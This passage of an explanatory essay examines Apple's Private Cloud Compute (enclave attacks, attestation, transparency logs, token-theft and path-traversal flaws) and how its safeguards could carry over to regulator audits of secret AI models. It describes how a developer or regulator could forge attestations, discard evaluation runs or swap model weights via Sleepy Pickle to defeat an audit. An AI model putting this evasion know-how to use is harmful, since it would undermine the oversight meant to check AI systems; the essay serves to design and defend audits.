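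Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both say their products aren't meant to prevent this kind of physical attack. A software update couldn't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the part of the processor that encrypts memory. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic. An earlier Intel design for consumer processors resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

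The vendors' decision to exclude physical attacks is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, since a large cloud company has little to gain from breaking into its own servers. But designers who build on the vendors' hardware may forget the exclusion. *OpenPcc* considers a cloud operator who controls the physical hardware and colludes with the provider of the AI service. It argues that they couldn't forge an attestation because they can't reach the necessary keys. Yet its prototype ran on a fifth-generation Xeon, and *TEE.fail* had already shown that such keys can be taken from that type of processor. *OpenPcc* leaves leaks from protected memory to the chip makers, and the chip makers leave physical attacks to whoever owns the building, so nobody covers the risk that the owner is the attacker.

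Restricting physical access doesn't stop every attack on the keys either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret. Losing it is worse than losing a single key, because a security update normally gives the chip a new attestation key, and someone with the root secret can compute that one too. A machine could then appear up to date while an attacker controls it.

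None of this work reports a successful attack on an Apple chip. CyberInsider lists Intel's and AMD's protections as defeated by TEE.fail, and the other accounts add only Nvidia's. This is little evidence that an Apple chip would resist the same attacks, because researchers can buy an Intel or AMD server and take it apart, while PCC nodes are custom-built machines that stay in Apple's hands. The attacks are relevant to the newer part of PCC that runs on Google Cloud, because it uses Intel's and Nvidia's TEEs. As further protection, Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware there and requires at least two independent roots of trust for the most sensitive components.

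### Proving where a machine is

These attacks make it important to know where a machine is and who has access to it. Sakurai observes that attestation proves what code is running but not where. An attacker could run a TEE at home, break into it, and present its attestation as if it came from a guarded data centre.

Sakurai's remedy is for the owner of the data centre to vouch for individual chips. All the major commercial TEEs give each processor a unique identifier. The owner signs a certificate for each installed machine's identifier, and customers check that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches the one in the certificate. An attestation key stolen from another machine fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The check added about five milliseconds on the Intel systems in the test. If the owner sells a machine or finds that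 somebody has broken into it, the owner can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel and AMD have developed similar endorsements, though AMD's is mainly for cloud companies.

PCC has had something like this from the start. Apple's certificate shows that a node has passed through Apple's process, and a phone will not accept an otherwise identical machine without one. Edera is right that this approach depends on Apple's supply chain, but the attacks of 2025 suggest that a commercial TEE also needs a trustworthy owner. Memory encryption reduces what the customer has to trust that owner with, and it works best when the owner also guards the machine.

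In an audit, however, the machine's owner may be its most likely attacker. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the owner's machines. If the developer hosts the audit, this kind of certificate would prove to the regulator that the developer controls the machine, which is what the regulator was worried about.

A scheme that Sakurai considers too expensive may suit an audit better. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a joint register of where each chip is. Its measures include sending members to see machines in person, and a majority must approve each new entry. Sakurai objects that this is slow and costly compared with a certificate that one organisation can issue in milliseconds. That is a strong objection for a cloud company with many thousands of servers, but sending a few people to look at a machine is cheap for a single audit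 of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

### Who should hold the audit machine

Suppose the developer keeps the machine in its own building and has skilled engineers, unlimited time and a motive to cheat. It extracts the attestation key and waits for the regulator to send its random number. It then puts that number into a report, adds the measurements both sides agreed on and an encryption key of its own, and signs it. The random number offers no protection, because the report is new. The regulator finds that everything matches and sends the encrypted test. The developer decrypts the questions, runs them on any model it chooses, and signs whichever score it prefers.

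The regulator couldn't tell this from an honest audit. An honest developer also couldn't prove that it hadn't tampered with its own machine.

If the regulator keeps the machine, the developer is the one at risk. The regulator could forge a report in the same way and receive weights it can decrypt. An official might do this for money or because an intelligence service asked. The developer could not take the weights back and might never find out.

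| Who holds the machine | What a dishonest holder could do | Claims at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Forge the attestation, read the test and invent the score | Identity, integrity, test secrecy |
| The regulator | Forge the attestation and copy the weights | Weight secrecy |
| A cloud company independent of both | Either of these, alone or with the help of one side | All four, though it has less to gain |
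| The developer and the regulator together | Little, unless one side gets past the other's seals and observers | All four, if the guarding is poor |

An independent cloud company is the most convenient choice, but finding one for every developer may be hard. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud company. Joint custody takes more work but fits the situation better, because neither side has to trust the other with the machine. Most of Apple's procedure could serve as a model for joint custody.

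The regulator could buy the machine on the open market, from a manufacturer with no stake in the result, and pick it at random so that nobody knows in advance which one to tamper with. It could also check what is inside instead of relying on the seller. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), from the American standards institute NIST, demonstrates how an organisation can verify that the components and firmware of the computers it acquires are genuine and unaltered. The developer would do its own checks. Both sides would take images of the components, and each would put its own seal on the case and record the chip's identifier. During the audit, the machine would stand in a room that neither side may enter alone.

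The developer and the regulator would then each certify the attestation key, as the chip maker does, and neither would send its secret unless all three signatures were valid. Neither side could substitute a key from another machine, because the other would not have signed it. To forge a report, one side would have to extract the key from this particular machine while the other side's observer was in the room. Such an attack can take 15 minutes, so the observer couldn't leave even for a short break.

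After the software attack on AMD's processor, neither side should be able to administer the machine alone, because somebody with administrator access may not need to open the case. The parties should also rule out any type of processor with a known flaw of this kind and require current security updates. The client in *OpenPcc*'s prototype accepts processors whose updates are out of date, which may be sensible for a service that has to stay available but is a needless risk in an audit. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says that cloud providers need to let customers attest the whole "trusted computing base", meaning every component whose failure could break the protection. An audit should meet at least that standard, including for the software that manages the machine from outside the TEE.

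Joint custody would be harder for the largest models, which need many chips and possibly several servers. The parties would have to inspect and guard all of them. They would still have to trust the chip maker. If it had kept copies of the keys, it could help one side deceive the other, and no seal or observer would reveal this. The parties can reduce the risk by requiring evidence from two unrelated chip makers. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, shouldn't supply the only root of trust for an audit of its own model.

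Most of PCC's hardware safeguards carry over to audits of secret models. Imaging, seals, tamper switches, repeated inspection and individual certificates don't depend on Apple's technology, and a regulator that runs audits regularly could have an outside auditor examine its procedures every quarter, as Apple does. The observers would have to answer to both sides, and both sides would have to sign the certificates. Apple's role as the sole issuer of certificates doesn't carry over, because a developer in that role could certify a key of its own and, without attacking a chip, produce a complete set of valid records for a test that never took place.

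## The public log of software releases

A user's device accepts a PCC node only if the node's measurements match a release in Apple's public log, which contains the measurements of all code that runs on PCC. Apple keeps this as a transparency log, so it can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Otherwise, it could list a malicious release briefly and then delete the entry. With Apple's research tools, anyone with a suitable Mac can list the releases, check the log's consistency and download the matching software. Ordinary users can also review log data on their own devices, according to Dittmar and colleagues.

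Web browsers already rely on similar logs. A website proves its identity with a certificate for its encryption key, and a careless or hacked certificate company could issue a false one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes public logs of certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). Anyone can look through these logs for suspect entries. The IETF acknowledges that the logs don't themselves prevent false certificates, but they let interested parties detect them. The IETF hopes browsers will eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force certificate companies to log every certificate they issue. Apple has put itself under the same pressure, because it can't use a PCC release that it doesn't list.

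### Hash trees and proofs

Apple compares its log to the "log-backed map" behind iMessage Contact Key Verification, a feature that helps users confirm whom they are messaging. A log-backed map is a lookup table with a log of every change to it. The Security Guide describes the protocol for communicating with the PCC log in an appendix. The details may differ from the textbook design, which is a hash tree (or Merkle tree).

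Suppose the log has eight entries, $e_1$ to $e_8$. The operator hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \qquad R_8 = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678}).$$

The last hash, $R_8$, is the root. It depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, and this statement is the log's signed head.

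A phone doesn't need the whole log to check that a release is in it. To prove that $e_3$ is there, the operator supplies three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The phone hashes $e_3$ itself and works its way up:

$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \qquad R_8 = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678}).$$

If the result equals the root in the signed head, $e_3$ is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. Android's documentation describes the same procedure for a log of phone software. The phone recomputes the root, then verifies the log's signature with a key stored on the device.

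A proof for a tree with $2^k$ entries needs $k$ hashes, so each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can have. A proof needs 3 hashes for 8 entries and 20 for 1,048,576. With SHA-256, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, whereas the hashes of all the entries would be about 34 megabytes.

An inclusion proof says nothing about whether the operator has kept the older entries. For that, a researcher needs a consistency proof, which connects an old signed head to a new one. Suppose a researcher saved the head when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The two roots are

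$$R_6 = H(h_{1234} \| h_{56}), \qquad R_8 = H\big(h_{1234} \,\|\, H(h_{56} \| h_{78})\big).$$

The operator supplies $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The researcher uses the first two to recompute the old root and all three to recompute the new one. If Apple had removed or altered $e_3$ in the meantime, $h_{1234}$ would be different, and no set of hashes that Apple could find would produce both roots. But the proof only works for someone who has an old head. Someone who first looks at the log today can't tell what it contained last year unless somebody else kept a record.

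### Up to 90 days without a binary

A log entry consists of measurements, which are hashes, and a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. Apple publishes the binaries, the machine code that the nodes run, within 90 days of the log entry or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Apple's announcement gives no reason for the delay, but one possibility is that server software may contain hints of unannounced products.

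Someone who sent PCC a request on 10 March could rely on the phone's check that the node was running the logged release. Apple also couldn't pass off a cleaner program as that release later, because its hash wouldn't match. But the user could not rely on any outsider having read the code. If a researcher discovered in June that the release had saved copies of requests, it would be too late to protect this user. Until the binaries are published, the log is mainly a deterrent, since Apple knows that it will have to publish the evidence. Apple could even replace a release after six weeks, before its binaries are due.

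An audit shouldn't have such a gap, because the regulator can lose its secret questions only once.

A researcher can confirm that a published binary matches the log and then study it, but machine code is slow to read. With a reproducible build, the researcher could read the source code instead and know that it matches the software in use. Apple logs PCC releases and publishes the binaries, but the builds are not reproducible, and Apple has released the source code of only some components.

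Other companies use different transparency measures. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that Intel publishes source code for important parts of its TEE software, with extensive documentation and reproducible builds. AMD's comparable firmware is also open source but lacks even basic documentation. Amazon published the findings of an outside audit of its Nitro system's design, but there is no technical guarantee that its machines match that design. PCC does better than Nitro in this respect, because the log ties each published binary to the nodes that run it.

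In the same paper's study of more than 800 non-experts, people felt more comfortable sharing personal data as a system became more transparent. Some misunderstood what transparency meant, but an extra minute of explanation at least halved these misconceptions. *Transparency Logs*, from the log builders at transparency.dev, warns of a similar mistake: people often do some of the checks on a log and believe they have done them all. Some of these checks test whether the operator runs the log correctly, and another tests whether the entries are safe to rely on.

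### Different logs for different people

A dishonest log operator can get around the proofs above because it holds the signing key and can sign two different trees. Suppose Apple wanted to run a malicious release without researchers noticing. It could keep one log with eight honest entries for the researchers and another with a ninth, malicious entry for certain phones. In this attack, called a split view, every inclusion and consistency proof would still be valid in its own tree.

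Apple knows about the danger, because it prohibits the practice in the outside certificate logs that its products trust. Under the rules of Apple's Certificate Transparency log program, a log must not present conflicting views of its tree to different parties or at different times. The same problem comes up in encrypted messaging, where a dishonest provider could give one user a false key for another and read their messages. IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) describes how a group of users can make sure that they all see the same keys.

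Comparing signed heads can expose a split view, but phones don't normally exchange them with researchers. Two signed heads with the same number of entries and different roots prove that the operator cheated, and the operator can't deny its own signatures. The operator also has to keep the two audiences on separate trees permanently, because a phone that has accepted the false tree would find no valid consistency proof connecting it to the honest one.

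Witnesses can make this comparison for them. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps a record of the last head it saw. When the operator produces a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the head only if the proof is valid. This takes little work because the witness doesn't need to read any software. The phone accepts a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

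The number of signatures the phone should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are $n$ witnesses and the phone requires $k$ signatures, two conflicting heads need $2k$ signatures between them. At least $2k - n$ witnesses must therefore have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. A threshold of four raises this to three, but then the log stops working for new releases if two witnesses are offline.

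PCC doesn't appear to have witnesses. When Apple released its research tools in October 2024, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News asked Apple to add witness signatures to the log. Apple didn't mention witnesses when it announced the move to Google Cloud in June 2026. This is thin evidence, and Apple may have added witnesses since. An outside observer monitors the preparation of Apple's servers, but that is a different job from witnessing the log.

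Without witnesses, users depend partly on another PCC protection, which is meant to keep Apple's servers from knowing which user is sending a request. This would make it hard for Apple to show a false log to only one person. Apple could show the false log to phones at random, but the more phones it deceived, the more likely one of them would belong to a researcher.

### A secret order from a government

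A company may also cheat because a government forces it to. In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to iCloud data that users around the world had protected with end-to-end encryption. British law forbids companies to disclose such orders, but somebody leaked this one to the press in February. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the encryption option, Advanced Data Protection, to new users in Britain. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the press reported a new order that covered only British users.

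These orders concerned iCloud, but a government could make a similar demand about PCC. Suppose it secretly orders Apple to run a special build that copies a suspect's requests. Since the node receives requests without the sender's identity, the build has to search the text of every request for the suspect's name or address. Apple also has to list the build in the public log, or phones won't send it any requests.

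On the first day, anyone watching the log sees a new release, but only its measurements, which look no more suspicious than those of a routine update. The build can collect data before the binaries are due. Apple then has to publish the special build, a substitute, or nothing. Researchers might find the copying code in the special build. A substitute wouldn't match the logged hash, and anyone who looked would notice a missing binary. The suspect still wouldn't learn that they were the target, and the log wouldn't show which government had given the order.

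Apple and the government could also avoid listing a suspicious build at all.

| How Apple could comply | What outsiders could notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| List a special build and publish it | Code that copies requests, if a reader finds it | After publication, due within 90 days |
| List a special build and publish a harmless substitute | A hash that doesn't match the log | As soon as someone checks the substitute |
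| List a special build and publish nothing | A release without binaries | Once the deadline passes |
| Disguise the copying code in a routine release | An odd piece of code among many ordinary ones | Perhaps never |
| Show some phones a different log | Two conflicting signed heads, if someone compares them | Perhaps never |
| Certify a false node that claims to run an existing release | Nothing in the software log | Not from this log |

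The photograph-retaining program in Husain and Nguyen's experiment showed that disguised code is a serious possibility. Their log was fixed before the experiment began, so they didn't test split views or consistency proofs, but testing these would not have exposed the program. As they put it, a log constrains the silent replacement of a release, but it doesn't show what a release does with the data.

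A false node is worse, because it needs no new release. Another Hacker News commenter argued that protection against this depends on Apple's employees blowing the whistle if they receive a powerful enough order, or on the outside auditor being willing and able to shut down Apple Intelligence. A public log of certified machines would let outsiders count the certificates. Apple's ledger of the Google Cloud hardware is append-only, but the announcement doesn't say whether outsiders can read it.

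The government might also order Apple to change the iPhone's software so that it skips the check, which PCC's log wouldn't show because it covers only the servers. Or it could openly do what happened in Britain, leaving Apple to withdraw the protection. So the log can't guarantee that users escape a secret order, but it makes the simplest way of carrying one out risky, because exposure no longer depends on a leak. Witnesses in several countries would also make it harder to order a split view, because no single government could compel them all.

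### Logging models and audit runs

A similar log would be useful in an audit of secret weights. A developer could log the hash of each set of weights it intends to deploy, and the audit machine could log each test. The entries would not have to reveal the weights or the questions.

The scores need more care than the weights, because a whole-number percentage has only 101 possible values. A competitor could hash all of them and see which one matches the log. The machine should therefore combine the score $s$ with a long random string $r$ and log

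$$C = H(r \,\|\, s).$$

Nobody can work out the score from $C$ without knowing $r$. Once the machine gives the regulator $r$ and $s$, the regulator can check that they produce $C$, and nobody can later claim that the score was different. The same method prevents someone who has a copy of the questions from confirming that it is genuine.

One audit might produce the following entries:

1. The developer registers a set of weights with the hash 7d1c.
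2. The machine records that run 1 is about to start, with the hashes of the weights and the audit code and a hash of the test combined with a random string.
3. The machine receives an inclusion proof for that entry, and only then decrypts the test.
4. The machine records the end of the run and the disguised score.

An interrupted run has a recorded start but no recorded end. The regulator could record such runs itself, but a shared log would also let a second regulator or a court check that the record was complete.

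Discarding runs can change a reported score considerably. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 27 runs will on average be about 6 points below the model's true average. A developer who reported only that run could report 38% for a model whose true average is 44%. If the developer has to log all 27 runs before they start, the regulator can take the average or ask why there were so many.

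The rule covers only the regulator's test. A developer can still write its own questions on the same subject, try them on fifty versions of its model in private, and register the version that does best. Those experiments don't appear in the log because they never involve the audit machine. The log also can't show whether a developer is using unregistered weights unless the servers that answer customers have to attest the weights they run. That requirement would stop a developer from quietly replacing the audited model, because the new one would need an entry too.

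A public log would take away some of a developer's privacy. If the developer registered one set of weights in March and nine in the first week of June, its competitors could guess that a launch was near. If it started six audit runs that month and released nothing, they might guess that the model had failed. The IETF's certificate standard has a similar problem, and its security considerations include leaks of information about internet domain names.

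The parties can hide some of this. They could add a fixed number of entries every week, say 50, and fill the unused places with hashes of random strings, which look the same as real entries. The developer must then prove to the regulator which entries are filler. Otherwise, it could pass off an embarrassing version as filler. Alternatively, the parties could let only the regulator and the witnesses read the entries and show the public just the signed heads. This would hide the details of the timing, but customers and researchers would have to trust the regulator and the witnesses to notice a replacement.

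If the developer ran the log alone, a split view would be easier to create than in PCC. Millions of phones use Apple's log, and Apple isn't supposed to know who is asking. An audit log might have a dozen regular readers, and the developer would know most of them. The developer could show the regulator a log without the failed runs and show its business customers a log with a different model. Witnesses are therefore more important for an audit log than in PCC, and the regulator should be one of them.

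The parties could instead use several logs with different operators, as the web does for certificates, so that runs could still be logged when one log is down. Apple requires certificate logs to be available 99% of the time, which permits more than three and a half days of downtime a year. If an audit has to log each run before starting it, no run can start while its only log is down. But with several logs, the regulator would have to read every log, because any of them might contain a failed run. An audit log would have few entries, and most audits can wait a few days, so one log with several witnesses seems better.

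The regulator shouldn't run that log without witnesses either. Under political pressure, it might want to delete a bad result for a favoured company or invent a failed run for one it disliked. Witnesses from universities or other countries would notice a deletion. The log should also accept only results that the audit machine has signed with its attested key, so that the regulator can't invent a run.

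## Outside inspection and what it has found

Apple's log identifies the software that PCC nodes run, but someone still has to study that software to find out whether it protects users' data. Outsiders have been able to do this since October 2024. They have found a serious flaw in the program that sets up each node, weaknesses in the tokens that give devices access to the service, and several cases where Apple's servers didn't behave as its documents described.

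### What Apple gives researchers

Apple's published binaries include the Secure Enclave's operating system and the program that loads the main operating system, both unencrypted. Apple had not done this for any earlier platform, according to the copy of its June 2024 announcement on ComputerBase, a German technology site. In October 2024, Apple released source code for selected components, including the code that builds and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that sends requests, a filter that limits what a node's logs may reveal, and the research tools. The licence lets people analyse this code but restricts other uses.

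The Virtual Research Environment (VRE) runs the node software on any Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The programs that handle requests are the same as on a real node, though Apple had to adapt the startup process and the kernel, the core of the operating system. A researcher can start a release, send it questions, change its code and watch what happens. The contents list that ConductAtlas recorded also mentions "shadow tunneling", a way to replace parts of the cloud software with programs the researcher controls.

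The VRE runs a demonstration model, so researchers can study how the software handles a request, but they learn nothing about the model that serves Apple's customers.

They also can't study the chips in Apple's data centres this way. Trail of Bits had earlier disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that let one user of a machine read a chatbot's answers to another user. In June 2024, Apple's M2 chips still had the flaw, but Nvidia's hardware never had it. The VRE uses a virtual Secure Enclave and the graphics processor of the researcher's own Mac, so a similar flaw in a PCC node might not show up in the VRE.

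Apple pays for serious findings, with rewards from $50,000 for data that leaks through a configuration mistake to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any privileges. These rewards haven't changed since 2024, when Apple described them as comparable to those for iOS. Its top reward for an attack on a device is now $2,000,000, so researchers who want the largest prize have a reason to study the phone instead.

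### Tokens that worked when they shouldn't

Dittmar and colleagues studied the real service instead of the VRE. They took apart the software on a Mac mini running macOS 15.5, then confirmed that an iPhone running iOS 26.2 used the same implementation. Both followed Apple's published protocol. Summarising a text or turning it into a table required PCC, while proofreading and image generation stayed on the device. The software makes this choice without telling the user, and no setting keeps all the work on the device.

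A device has a credential showing that it is eligible for PCC. It exchanges this credential for a supply of one-time tokens and uses one per request. Apple designed the credential and tokens so that its servers cannot link them to a person. The researchers altered the credentials and tokens on their own machines to see what Apple's servers would accept.

| What the researchers sent | Result |
|---|---|
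| A credential, one-time tokens, or both, from another Mac | Accepted |
| One-time tokens that had expired | Refused |
| A one-time token they had already used | Reuse worked 2 to 5 times, then failed |
| A credential consisting entirely of zeros | Refused |
| A credential with zeros in the field for the challenge or the key identifier | Refused |
| A credential with zeros for its type, random number and signature | Accepted |

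Reusing tokens still worked after the researchers restarted the computer and invalidated the credential, so an open connection doesn't explain it. To prevent reuse, Apple's gateway, which checks tokens before requests reach a node, has to keep a record of every used token until it expires. If Apple runs many gateways and they share this record with a delay, a token could work a few times before all of them receive the update. This explanation is a guess that outsiders can't check. The harm is small, since a reused token mainly uses some of Apple's computing time.

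The first row of the table contradicts Apple's documentation, which said the servers verify that a one-time token came from the credential sent with it. Apple built the tokens so that this check is possible. Each contains the value

$$\text{nonce} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{credential} \,\|\, \text{salt}),$$

where the salt is a string that differs from token to token. Someone who has the credential, the salt and the token can recompute the hash and see whether they belong together. The same calculation could show that several requests came from one device, so a check that would expose stolen tokens also weakens the user's privacy. Apple limits this risk by giving all three values only to the node that processes the request.

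Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, showed that a thief can use stolen tokens on another device because the tokens aren't tied to devices. The victim has to run a malicious program and approve its request to read stored passwords and keys, which the researchers think many people would do. In one experiment, they used up a Mac's daily allowance and kept requesting new credentials until Apple refused to issue any more. They then copied the credential and tokens from a second Mac to the first, which could then use the service again. In another experiment, they used up the second Mac's allowance from the first. The second Mac's owner would have seen only a message that Apple Intelligence was currently unavailable.

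The thief can use the service for free but can't see the victim's past requests. The victim can't cancel the stolen credential, which remains valid for several days, and Apple can't trace the thief because the system hides who sent each request. Zhou and colleagues conclude that only a cryptographic link between a token and its rightful user would prevent this kind of theft.

Apple confirmed the attack and paid a reward. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-43509. In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to storage that only programs with a special permission from Apple can read. Zhou and colleagues reported that a determined attacker could still extract them, and Apple was working on further patches when they published.

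Apple responded differently to Dittmar and colleagues, thanking them and clarifying its documentation but leaving the protocol and the checks as they were. This may be because the theft harmed users, while most of the findings of Dittmar and colleagues concerned controls that protect Apple from overuse. Still, Apple changed its documents to resolve a contradiction between them and its servers.

### 40,000 questions for Apple's model

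Dittmar and colleagues also tested the model itself, without Apple's help. Apple offers no public interface for this, so they had to switch off two macOS security features to send their own questions. Each credential allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and heavy use could block it for a month or two. In slides presented in June 2026, they reported sending more than 40,000 requests with more than 60 credentials in about 20 hours of continuous testing.

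The researchers tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that Apple had used in its own evaluations. When they gave the model five worked examples before each question, as Apple did in 2024, it scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. When they let it reason step by step, its score was between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025. They suspect differences in the model's settings explain most of the gap. But Apple may also have used a different version of the questions or different prompts, or tested a slightly different model from the one on its servers.

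A regulator would face the same problem in checking the identity claim. Apple had published scores for a model, but thousands of questions couldn't establish whether its customers were getting answers from that model.

The researchers also looked for signs that the servers kept earlier requests. Their chat program sent each question without the earlier conversation, so any trace of that conversation in an answer would have meant that Apple was storing it. They found none. This is good evidence that the servers don't use old requests to answer new ones, but a server that saved every request and never used it would also have passed the test, so someone has to inspect the software to rule that out.

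When Dittmar and colleagues repeated selected questions, they got the same answers, so the model didn't appear to change between December 2025 and early March 2026. In other tests, the model declined to choose between job applications that were identical except for the applicants' names, and when the researchers forced it to choose, it always picked the first. They also gave 31 moral dilemmas to Apple's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the four models disagreed on 14. The researchers take these differences as evidence that Apple trained its own model, but the evidence is weak because different instructions can also make the same model answer differently.

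### A flaw in the program that sets up each node

Drinor Selmanaj used the VRE to find a flaw in the node software, which he describes in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a node starts. This program downloads and installs the node's configuration and software packages with full administrator privileges.

The flaw was a path traversal, a common mistake in programs that unpack archives. An archive contains a name and location for each file, and a program that doesn't check those locations can write files outside the intended folder. An attacker who could supply an archive to darwin-init could therefore write files elsewhere on the node. Selmanaj used this flaw to send the node's telemetry, the measurements it reports about its own operation, to a server he controlled.

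MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, states that an attacker in a "privileged network position" might have been able to leak sensitive information. Such an attacker needed some control over the network around the node. Apple fixed the flaw with better validation in PCC release 5E290.3, and the entry appeared on 18 May 2026. Selmanaj received $150,000, the maximum for attacks from that position. The same reward covers users' requests and other sensitive information about them, so the amount doesn't show which was at risk. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists a leak of telemetry.

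The entry rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium, based on a high risk to confidentiality and no risk to integrity. That is hard to reconcile with Selmanaj's account, because someone who can write files as an administrator can usually change how a machine behaves. PCC's list of approved code should have stopped him from adding a program. But the telemetry's destination was probably a setting, and a node with an altered setting could still have passed a check of its code.

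According to MITRE, the flaw affected every release before the fixed one. If this is literally true, the flaw was already discoverable when the VRE came out in October 2024, almost 19 months before the catalogue listed a fix. The published binaries and a possible six-figure reward did not guarantee a quick discovery.

A flaw like this would be more dangerous in an audit than its score indicates. Few people have a privileged position on Apple's internal network, but whoever hosts an audit machine automatically has that position on the machine's network. The audit machine must also accept large files from two parties that may distrust each other, so the code that opens those files needs especially careful inspection.

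### Source code, settings and builds

Apple's servers seemed to skip a signature check that is in its published source code. Zhou and colleagues found a likely explanation in that code. The node checks the credential, but a setting called enforceTGTValidation determines whether a failed check stops the request, and by default the request continues. So the servers may well run the published code. Apple's documentation had also described the check as a future measure.

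Having the setting off wouldn't fully explain these results, because the node should then let any bad credential through, yet Apple's service refused those with a wrong challenge or key identifier. Some other check may have caught them, perhaps on the user's own device. Outsiders can test what a real node accepts, but they can't see the setting's value.

Selmanaj found another gap in the published source. A function that should have validated part of a node's configuration was empty. Apple may have removed its contents before publication, or it may always have been empty. His attack worked in the VRE, which runs Apple's actual binaries, so the real program probably had no effective check there either.

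Researchers wouldn't have to infer this from an attack if the builds were reproducible. But Apple has published only part of the build process. According to *OpenPcc*, that part is enough to verify what runs but not to rebuild it. The binaries are also harder to read because they lack symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and data.

Publishing all of the source still wouldn't be enough, because compiling the same code twice can produce two different files, for example when the compiler records the time or a folder name. Engineers have to find and remove every such difference. According to *OpenPcc*, tools exist for each layer of a system, but nobody has yet combined them into a complete reproducible build at production scale. The paper's own prototype, which starts from a Debian image, doesn't meet the requirement either.

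An audit has an easier task, because it needs only one machine image, which can leave out everything a consumer service requires. The developer, the regulator and a university could each build the image from the same source before the audit, and go ahead only if all three get the same hash. They would also have to agree on the settings and include them in the measurement, because even a perfect rebuild of Apple's node software would not have revealed whether enforceTGTValidation was on.

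### Who looked, and for what

Researchers can inspect the node software and the programs on their own devices, but Apple doesn't publicly document how the service that issues one-time tokens validates credentials, so they had to discover token reuse by trial and error.

The reward rules also influence what people look for. Apple pays only for the first complete report of an exploitable flaw and rejects reports of theoretical flaws. Sound criticisms, such as that the builds aren't reproducible or that Apple could show different people different logs, probably won't earn a reward. Flaws in other companies' hardware don't qualify either, even though part of PCC now runs on Intel and Nvidia chips at Google.

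Researchers who publish before Apple releases a fix lose the reward. This protects users from attackers, but the public list of flaws is always out of date as a result. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days.

Nobody knows how many people have examined PCC and found nothing. Even Apple can't know, because a researcher without a result has nothing to report. The number matters a great deal. Suppose a serious flaw exists and each competent team that looks has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that $n$ independent teams all miss it is

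$$0.9^n,$$

which is 59% for five teams and about 0.5% for fifty. If nobody has reported a flaw, that means very little in the first case and is strong evidence in the second. In practice, the teams aren't independent, because they use the same tools and may overlook the same things. Some users of the VRE weren't even studying privacy. Dittmar and colleagues mention people who used it to examine Apple's startup software or to run a virtual iPhone.

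A paid examination, such as the one Ernst & Young carried out for Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), at least has a stated scope and period. A regulator could combine the two approaches by paying two teams to inspect the audit software separately for a fixed number of weeks. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, and $m$ of these are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

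Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. The regulator would still have a figure to discuss, which a public reward programme can't provide.

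### A stand-in for the secret model

Much of an audit can be open to the public. The regulator could publish the operating system, the audit program and the test harness, which puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. Instead of the secret weights, people could use an open model, such as the Llama model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, along with a practice test.

Volunteers could then try to cheat, either as a dishonest developer who submits a booby-trapped file of weights to steal the questions or change the score, or as a dishonest regulator who writes a test that leaks weights through its result. Because the stand-in is public, anyone can work out what the score should be. If the model gets 41 of 100 practice questions right on an ordinary computer, it should get about 41 on the audit machine. Chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change a few answers,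 so the organisers would first have to measure how much the score normally varies. A volunteer who makes the machine report 25, or recovers a single practice question, has found a flaw worth paying for.

Volunteers could start by inspecting the code that loads the weights. Trail of Bits has demonstrated an attack called Sleepy Pickle, which swaps a model's weights as the computer loads them. It exploits a common file format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. In an audit, the file could have the expected hash while the model in memory was different. The audit program should therefore accept only a format that holds nothing but numbers, and volunteers should try to make it accept something else.

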